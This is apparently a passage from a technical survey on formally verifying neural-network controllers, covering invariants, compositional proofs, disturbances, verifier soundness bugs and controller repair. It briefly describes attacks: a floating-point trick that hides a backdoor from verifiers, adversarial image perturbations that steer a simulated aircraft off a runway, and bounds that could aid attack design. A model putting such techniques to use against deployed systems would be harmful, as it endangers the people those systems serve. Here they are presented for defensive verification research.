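The first part moves the state in the direction in which B falls fastest. S is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the second part moves the state along curves on which B stays constant. B therefore never increases. For example, if B is x² + y² − 1, the first part moves the state towards the origin and the second makes it circle the origin, so the state spirals inwards. The program then places the initial states near the minimum of B and the bad states where B is high. Rescaling and shifting the variables brings the total to 100,000 examples.

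A sum-of-squares solver checks the model's answers. Because B is fixed, the solver only has to find λ and similar helper functions, which is the easy part of the joint search. On 1,000 new systems, the method succeeded for 61.0%, compared with 58.7% for FOSSIL 2.0 and 36.4% for PENBMI, a solver that searches for B and the helper functions together. FOSSIL was better with two variables (95.2% compared with 81.6%), but with five variables its success rate fell to 24.3%, compared with 50.0% for the language model. However, the test systems came from the same generator as the training examples. The model may partly have learned to reverse the generator's procedure, and the results do not show how well it would do on systems that engineers design.

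*LLM2Cert* uses a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without fine-tuning. Its rule for systems that move in steps is the original one, with the signs reversed so that B is positive inside the invariant. The collection also includes problems about stability and finding an invariant set. The full procedure solved 81 of the 105 problems, 63 of them without feedback. It solved 40 of the 51 systems that at least one of five earlier tools could handle, but missed two that those tools had solved.

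The main advance is in how certificates are checked. SMT solvers are fast on polynomials but often fail on functions such as sines and exponentials. When they fail, the program passes the condition to a second agent that tries to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step. The agent may change the proof but not the statement, and it receives Lean's error messages after each failed attempt. Of the 81 successful certificates, 40 were for systems with non-polynomial terms. SMT solvers alone could confirm 18 of these and Lean alone 34, but together they confirmed all 40.

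One example has two variables, and its motion involves cos x₁. The initial states are within 0.6 of the origin, and the bad states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the unit disc around the origin as the invariant, along with a controller whose actions stay within the permitted limits. SMT solvers confirmed everything except the condition on the border. There, the proof has to show that 1 − x₁² − x₂² is rising, which means that the system is moving inwards. Its rate of change is

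2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,

where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². On the unit circle, the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The third is at least −0.7, because q is never below −1.4 and x₁x₂ is never above 0.5 (when x₁x₂ is negative, the term is positive). The fourth cannot be negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The rate is therefore at least 0.3. Lean accepted this argument on the third attempt, after the agent had corrected a wrong lemma name and a mistake in how it applied a lemma.

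None of the three projects tested a trained neural controller. Their controllers are formulas that the language model writes together with B, so it can choose a controller that makes the proof easy. It can't do this when the controller is already trained and fixed, but it could still propose B. A network verifier would then have to treat the network, the plant and B as one function and search for a state with B ≤ 0 whose next state has B > 0. Proposing a good B may be harder than checking it, because the models in these tests read a few lines of equations, whereas a neural controller consists of hundreds or thousands of weights.

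## Can a human proof about the plant reduce the work to one fact about the network?

For some systems it can. A person first finds a condition ψ on the controller and proves that any controller that meets ψ keeps the system inside an invariant. A proof assistant checks this proof, and a network verifier then proves that the given network meets ψ. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, express the split as two statements, which in simplified notation are:

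1. ψ(N)
2. for every controller f, ψ(f) ⇒ the system with controller f is safe forever

The second statement doesn't mention the network N. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to check the first statement again.

In the worked example, the plant is x′ = x + u and the invariant is [0, 3]. A controller f keeps the system in this set exactly when −x ≤ f(x) ≤ 3 − x for every x from 0 to 3. The example's network outputs 1 − 0.5x there, so it meets both bounds. Here ψ is just the step condition rearranged, because the plant only adds x and u. Like a bridge predicate, ψ separates the network from the plant, but a person can choose it before any network exists. The human proof contributes more when the plant has faulty sensors or keeps moving between decisions.

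### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, adapted a small example from Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road and must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. At each step the crosswind w changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position p changes by its sideways velocity v plus the new wind. A sensor measures p with an error of up to 0.25. The network reads the new measurement s′ and the previous one, s, and its output is added to v. A proof in the proof assistant Agda shows that the car never leaves the road if

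|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

whenever both measurements are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The 1.25 in ψ comes from the invariant that the car is on the road, the latest measurement is within its error, and |p + v + w| < 2. The next position is p + v + w plus a wind change of at most 1, so it is less than 3 metres from the centre. After the network acts, the new value of p + v + w is r − 2e′ + e, where r is the expression between the bars in ψ, and e′ and e are the new and old sensor errors. Its absolute value is below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2, so the invariant still holds. ψ does not involve the wind, and the verifier only has to examine a function of two inputs.

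### Writing the condition once

The network's inputs in this example are rescaled so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1, which turns the limit of 3.25 metres into 0.90625. Someone who writes ψ separately for training, the verifier and the proof assistant could easily end up with three different conditions. The false proof about Aurora came from a similar mistake in a query.

Vehicle is a language for writing ψ once, in units that an expert on the plant can read. Its compiler produces a penalty for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone changes the network after the check. The 2026 work extended Vehicle to three more proof assistants (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proved the car safe in all four.

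### How a dose moves through the blood

Vancomycert, the antibiotic controller that Sirman and colleagues built, has a plant that changes continuously between decisions. After a dose D, the model gives the drug's concentration at time t as

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), whatever the size of the dose, and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Daggitt and colleagues give a version of the proof with kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a safe limit C_safe of 30. With these constants the peak comes at t = 0.25 and its height is about 0.0415·D, so a dose of 200 adds at most 8.3. The total concentration is the sum of what each dose contributes.

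The safety requirement, that the concentration is at most 30, isn't inductive. If a recent dose is still entering the blood when the concentration is 29, the concentration can pass 30 even if the network gives nothing more. The proof therefore assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when the network makes its next decision, and the induction works because the concentration can only fall without a new dose.

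### From the invariant to ψ

Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most c and the new one contributes at most its peak. It is therefore enough that

c + K·N(c, temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight) ≤ C_safe

where K is the height of the peak per unit of dose. With the constants above, the network may give at most about 241 when c is 20, and nothing when c is 30.

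This condition is linear in the network's output, as Marabou requires. The exponentials in the drug model involve only time and the patient's constants. Fixing the time at the peak turns them into a single number, K, which multiplies the output. Small changes to the model would make the condition nonlinear. The simulator that produced the training data adjusts V to each patient's age and weight, which are also inputs to the network. Using the adjusted V in ψ would mean dividing the network's output by a function of its inputs, so Sirman and colleagues left the adjustment out.

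The user instead supplies V, kₐ and kₑ as fixed numbers for each patient. The Rocq proof works for any positive values with kₐ ≠ kₑ, but Marabou has to repeat its check when the numbers change. K is often irrational, so Vehicle uses decimal bounds on the exponentials, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. They are rounded so that any error makes K too high. In the example, the rounding raises K by about 0.1%.

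### The induction over doses

The theorem in Rocq states that the total concentration never exceeds C_safe, at any time and after any number of doses. Its proof is an induction on the number of doses:

- For a single dose, ψ ensures that c plus the dose's peak is at most C_safe, so the dose by itself stays below the limit too.
- For each further dose, the total before it takes effect is the same as without it, and the theorem already covers that case. Afterwards, the older doses contribute at most c and the new one at most its peak, so ψ again gives the limit.

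The total in this theorem counts only the doses that the controller has given. It leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, which also affects the first decision. The same argument would cover this drug if its concentration were already falling, but the published theorem doesn't include that case.

The proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. It also needed a fact about the derivative of the maximum of two functions that was missing from the library, so Daggitt and colleagues proved it and added it.

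### Checking the dosing network

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Marabou checked ψ for every concentration from 0 to C_safe, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. Because the check covers all combinations, the proof still holds if a patient's temperature changes during treatment, but not if it goes above 40 °C.

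The check needed a workaround because a violation of "at most 30" is a value strictly above 30, and Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore required the total to be strictly below the limit, so that a violation is "30 or more". But when c is exactly 30, even a dose of zero fails this requirement, so they applied it only for c up to 99% of the limit. In the last 1%, the dose has to be below a tiny threshold (0.001 in the example), and the proof treats any such dose as zero.

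Vehicle exports Marabou's results to Rocq as axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof, so a bug in Marabou or in the export could make the safety theorem false. Vehicle's developers have proved in Agda that its translations for training and for the verifier are correct, but haven't done so for its translation to proof assistants. They hope to replace the axioms with certificates that a proof assistant can check.

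The proof also does not show that the controller treats infections well, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate this. They wanted to show that a trained network can meet ψ. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a simple rule. Their model represents the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin have several.

### Deriving ψ from an existing proof

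Sirman and colleagues worked out ψ by hand. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced VerSAILLE, a method that computes ψ from an earlier safety proof. That proof is about a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state instead of choosing one. Experts have published such proofs for aircraft, trains of cars and other machines in differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs and differential equations together. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks them.

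Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the method with a car whose position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly, and does so at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any v for which p + T·v > 0. Since the car moves at constant velocity between decisions, its position stays positive throughout if it is positive at both ends. The invariant is p > 0, and VerSAILLE gives this condition on the network:

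if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0

For example, if T is half a second and the car is at 10 metres, the network may output any velocity above −20 metres per second. A general theorem guarantees that any network passing this check is safe for unlimited time.

For realistic vehicles ψ is seldom linear, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Teuber and his co-authors therefore built a verifier for polynomial conditions. It encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the linear queries to an ordinary network verifier. The enclosure can produce false alarms, so the polynomial verifier then checks each flagged region exactly. The network is a single linear function within such a region, so this check is much easier than an exact check of the whole network.

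They tried this on a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons and found that about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. They then trained it further, starting some of the runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network passed the check except in a small region where the cars are almost touching, which an emergency brake could cover. The proof about the plant stayed the same, and checking the new network took about two minutes. Of four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time, only one proved anything. It took almost twelve minutes to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states.

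### Aircraft that climb or descend

The main test of VerSAILLE was a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas the system in the first section tells them to turn. It has a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 neurons. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope safe for this problem, so the plant's proof could build on their work. The table shows the results when the other aircraft flies level.

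| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
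| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one failure, the system tells the pilot to climb and then orders a descent. Six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. The program took a long time on the unsafe networks because it lists every region where ψ fails, but it found the first counterexample in 2 to 83 minutes.

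The two safe results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict" and hold only for intruders in level flight. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both of these networks too.

### What the proof buys and what it costs

The proof assistant handles unlimited time and the motion between decisions, so the verifier only has to examine one decision. This is the main advantage over the automatic searches in earlier sections. The human proof can also use symbols for quantities such as braking power, so that one proof applies to many cars or patients.

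Even with such a proof, a network may fail the check. Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope safe for highway driving, then trained two networks, and both failed. The first violated ψ in 14,917 regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Many violations led to no crash because ψ is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking, but it violated ψ in 11,059 regions.

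The proof was useful anyway, because ψ can serve as a safety filter while the car drives. In 1,000 simulations with a braking car ahead, the first network crashed 996 times without the filter and never with it.

The human proof takes expert time, because someone has to understand the plant well enough to find the invariant and then put ψ into a form that a verifier accepts. For the highway, KeYmaera X checks all eight proofs in about three minutes, but people had to write them. The longest script proves that a simplified ψ, which the verifier can use, is equivalent to the one generated from the envelope. Sirman and colleagues expect the effort to deter companies that have no safety-critical property to verify.

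How much proof work people must do depends on how often the plant changes. A new network needs no new proof, and Sirman and colleagues argue that a different oral drug would change only the constants in their proof. A plant with new equations may need a new invariant and a new ψ. Programs can already do part of that work. The tool CESAR synthesises control envelopes for some systems, and the language-model agent described in the previous section wrote Lean proofs for small systems.

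## What does a proved invariant guarantee, and what does a failed search show?

A proved invariant guarantees that no run of the modelled system, however long, goes from a modelled initial state to a modelled bad state. A real machine can still fail if it differs from the model. The plant may move differently, the sensors may be wrong or under attack, the computer may round the network's outputs, or something harmful may happen between two control steps. The engineers may also have left out an initial state or a bad state, and the verifier may have a bug. A failed search for an invariant does not by itself show that the system is unsafe.

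### Starting states and bad states

The proof covers every run that starts inside the invariant, even outside the initial set. In the worked example, x′ is 1 + 0.5x for x up to 3 and 2x − 3.5 above that. Runs start in [0, 1], and states of 4 or more are bad. The invariant [0, 3] also covers a start at 2.7, but not one at 3.6, which leads to a bad state. A machine that restarts after a fault may begin outside the invariant. Vancomycert's theorem has a similar gap because it does not account for any drug already in the patient's blood.

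A missing bad state is harder to notice. Suppose values of x between 1.4 and 1.6 also damage the machine, but nobody listed them as bad. The set [0, 3] still meets all three conditions, even though the run from 0 goes to 1 and then 1.5. No verifier can detect this, because it checks only for the bad states it was given.

### How disturbances enter the proof

To prove safety under disturbances, one adds them to the plant's rule. In the worked example this gives

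x′ = x + N(x) + w,

where w can be any number of size up to W and can change at every step. For c between 2 and 3, the highest next state from [0, c] is 1 + 0.5c + W, so the set remains an invariant if W is at most 0.5c − 1. For c between 3 and 3.5, the limit is 3.5 − c. The set [0, 3] therefore survives any push of size up to 0.5, while [0, 2] and [0, 3.5] survive none.

No other invariant can prove safety against larger pushes than [0, 3] does here. With a constant push of 0.6, a run from x = 1 goes through 2.1, 2.65, 2.925, 3.0625, 3.225 and 3.55 to 4.2, which is a bad state. Any constant push above 0.5 eventually leads to a bad state, because the network's output is never below −0.5, so x rises at every step.

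A controller that could choose any action could withstand larger pushes. By aiming for 2 at every step, it would keep x between 0 and 4 as long as every push was smaller than 2. If pushes can reach 2, no controller can guarantee this. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive conditions of this kind for linear systems with constraints. Their formulas give disturbance sizes at which every controller must fail, which can help engineers choose motors and sensors but can also help someone design an attack.

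The term w can also represent errors in the plant model. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses a neural network as the plant model and adds an error term with a known upper limit. If the limit is correct, a proof that covers every error within it also applies to the real plant. But measurements on a sample of states do not prove that the limit holds for the other states.

### Choosing an invariant against an attacker

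[0, 2], [0, 3] and [0, 3.5] all prove the same system safe without disturbances, but the choice between them matters when there is an attacker. An engineer who has proved only [0, 2] has no guarantee against even the smallest push. A safety filter that uses [0, 3.5] would let x rise to 3.4, and pushes of 0.2 would then take it through 3.5 and 3.7 to 4.1.

The best choice also depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker can't push the system but can falsify the sensor, so that the network reads x + e instead of x. The network's output is zero or negative only for readings from 2 to 3.5. At the invariant's upper edge x must not rise, so the reading there has to stay within that range. An upper edge of 2.75 leaves the most room for sensor error in both directions.

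| Invariant | Largest push it survives | Largest sensor error it survives |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 2.75] | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| [0, 3] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 3.5] | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker can falsify the reading without limit, no invariant helps. A sensor stuck at 0 makes the network output 1 at every step, so x goes from 1 to 2, 3 and then 4.

### Proofs under state uncertainty

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to systems whose controllers rely on an estimate of the state. The method combines the sensor, estimator and controller into one loop whose only inputs are disturbances and estimation errors, then works backward on a grid to find every state from which some sequence of these inputs leads to failure.

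In one test, Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues set limits on the network's errors based on those they measured on test images. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those measured. With limits that cover 99.7%, the controller is unsafe, but other settings of the steering formula are still safe. The proof does not cover a run in which one of the rarer, larger errors occurs.

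In Lin and colleagues' second test, a neural controller steers a lunar rover around obstacles in the dark. Without headlights, the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 10 centimetres per second. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the network's actions for every permitted error, and the program uses these bounds to compute the unsafe states. Lin and colleagues used the result to derive a rule that turns on the headlights only when safety requires it. They also simulated random errors on the controller that the network had learned to imitate, but even 10,000 simulations from each grid point missed many unsafe states.

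A proof like this covers an attack only if the attack's effect on the estimate stays within the assumed limits. A tiny change to an image can have a large effect on a neural estimator's output. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) steered a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway with an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.021.

Their defence is a safety filter that runs a network verifier during operation. At each step, the verifier computes the range of estimates that the original image could have produced, and the filter widens this range by the estimator's normal error. The filter allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the range. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the best worst-case outcome. Each check takes about 0.03 seconds, and the aircraft acts every 0.1 seconds. Rober and colleagues proved that, with this filter, the safe set is an invariant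 if the attack is no stronger than assumed and the range of possible states is small enough. The filter can check the second condition only while the aircraft is moving.

### Controllers that see images

A controller that acts directly on images is harder to verify, because nobody has an exact rule for what image a camera will produce in each state. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, replace the camera with a neural image generator. The generator takes the state and ten more numbers, which represent features such as lighting and road texture, and produces a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. For a given starting state, α,β-CROWN checks whether the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps whatever values the ten numbers take.

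This part of the guarantee is deterministic, but the part about starting states is statistical. Ma and colleagues check n randomly chosen starts, and v of them pass. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start is safe is then at least

v/n − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

They used 2,000 starts. For 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.03, so if 1,900 starts (95%) passed, at least about 92% of all starts would be safe.

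The deterministic part depends on the assumption that every real image is close to one that the generator can produce for the same state. Ma and colleagues trained the generator on 20,000 images for each of two simulators and adapted one of them to a small physical car with another 400. More data makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it. Ma and colleagues also list the low resolution and the small number of environment variables as limitations.

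In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoid the generator by measuring the perception network's error. They use conformal prediction, which derives a limit from recorded errors. For example, if each of 99 recorded runs has one number describing its error, the error in a new run has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest of those numbers. Errors vary with the state (images may blur at high speed, for instance), so they compute separate limits for different regions of the state space. Ordinary reachability analysis then uses these limits.

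The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, so it does not cover runs in which an attacker chooses the images. It also covers only a fixed number of steps, as do the proofs of Ma and colleagues.

### Motion between control steps

Most controllers choose an action, hold it for a fixed time and then choose again. A proof that assumes continuous control may not hold for such a controller. If x in the worked example changes at the rate N(x) and the network updates its output continuously, x never leaves [0, 3]. But at x = 0 the network outputs 1, and holding that output for four time units would take x to 4.

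A proof about discrete steps can fail too, because it checks only the states at those steps. If a robot is on one side of a thin pole at one step and on the other side at the next, the proof can miss a collision in between. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes both problems.

One solution is to bound all the states the plant can reach before the next decision and check that none of them is bad. Another is to require a larger margin at each decision. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses such a margin in a safety filter, along with a limit that depends on the time between decisions. If the filter can find an action that meets the stricter condition, the system stays safe until the next decision.

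### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and most of them produce errors. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such errors, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and settled 3,164 queries correctly. These errors are not equally serious, since only a false UNSAT can make an unsafe controller pass.

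A competition can detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds the counterexample. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every query in one benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which describes this case, therefore tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

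*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each UNSAT answer for a much simpler program to check. Researchers have built such a checker and proved it correct. The proofs can be very large, but the methods in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) make them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

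### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a checked proof usually concerns an ideal network that uses exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. If the rounding errors have a known limit, one can treat them as another disturbance, and an invariant with enough slack will cover them. Without slack, a tiny error can matter. In the worked example, a single upward rounding error of one millionth at x = 3.5 doubles at every step and takes x past 4 in 19 steps.

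Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can make the difference between the ideal and deployed networks much larger. Their attack uses sums such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded down to 2²⁴. Researchers added a neuron that computes such a sum to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and used the result to switch on a hidden behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of the digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

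Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the hidden behaviour when it depended on a number format different from the verifier's own. Other versions depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can vary between processors or with the number of inputs it handles at once. Making the verifier's calculations more precise does not solve the problem, because it still examines the ideal network. The researchers expect that a sound method will have to follow the exact number format and order of operations on the deployed machine.

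### Three reasons for a failed search

A search for an invariant can fail because the system is unsafe, the permitted candidates are too restricted, or the checker is too imprecise. To find out which, an engineer can start with an exact calculation of the step that the checker reports as leaving the candidate.

If the exact step stays inside the candidate set, the checker was too imprecise, as interval arithmetic was for the unsplit set [0, 3]. Splitting the set into smaller pieces or using a more precise method can help. Lin and colleagues compared their method with the tool NNV on a rover's neural controller. NNV computed sets of unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. An engineer using NNV alone could reject many starting states that are safe.

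If the exact step does leave the candidate, the candidate is not an invariant, but the system may still be safe, as with [0, 3.8] in the worked example. The engineer can try other candidates of the same form. If they all fail, a richer form may be needed, as with the rotating point, for which a circle is an invariant but no polygon is. Some tools can prove that no invariant of the chosen form exists, which rules out an incomplete search as the reason for the failure.

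Only a run from an initial state to a bad state shows that the system is unsafe. If pushes of up to 0.6 are possible in the worked example, every search for an invariant fails because a seven-step run leads from the initial state 1 to the bad state 4.2. Tsujio and colleagues use reachability analysis to look for such runs in systems controlled by ordinary software. Their program computes bounds for groups of possible runs and classifies each group as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It discards the safe groups and simulates runs from the others, starting with the most promising. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this reduced the search time by up to 98.27%.

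Sometimes an engineer finds neither an invariant nor a bad run. Safety is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every such case, but changing the controller may make the system easier to prove safe.

### Repairing the controller

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use a failed proof to decide what to change in the controller. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that take the same action everywhere in a cell, as those of Jin and colleagues do. The controllers they tested run as Boolean circuits without floating-point arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problem in the controller itself.

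The program explores forward from the initial states, including the motion between decisions. If a set of states may lead to a bad state, it looks for another action in that cell. If every action fails, for instance because a car is already going too fast to brake in time, the program goes back one step and looks for a safe action that also leaves a safe choice at the next step. It goes further back if necessary. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all. If the exploration eventually finds no new states, the repaired controller is safe forever.

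Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers to follow another car, and ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took an average of 19 seconds when ReachECO was given only the states that count as collisions, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which braking can no longer prevent a collision. With both sets of states, it changed an average of 8.2% of the cells, whereas retraining the same kind of controller until it passed changed 96.9%.

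They also trained three controllers for the docking spacecraft from the ARCH competition and proved each one safe until the spacecraft docks. Before repair, one controller failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the initial region. Repairing it took about an hour and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another controller needed no changes.

A third problem shows how hard it can be to diagnose a failed proof. A controller that steers a car around two obstacles caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells and proved the new controller safe after 42 seconds. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the verifier's bounds may have been too wide. The repair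 does not show which explanation is correct.

ReachECO may also return "unknown". If it has tried every available action and the solver has not timed out, no choice of one action per cell can pass its check. A safe controller may still exist, because a rejected controller might pass with more precise bounds, and smaller cells would allow controllers that were outside the search.
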